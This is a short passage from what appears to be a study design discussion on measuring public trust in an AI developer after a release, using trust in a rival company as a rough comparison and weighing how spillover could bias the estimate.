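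The random accounts show the effect of each message but not of the release, because everyone experiences the release. Trust in the rival provides a rough comparison. If trust in the developer falls from 4.2 to 3.9 while trust in the rival falls from 4.1 to 4.0, the release may explain about 0.2 of the 0.3-point fall. The true effect could be larger, because a bad release can also damage trust in the rival. The questions about AI in general would help show whether that happened.
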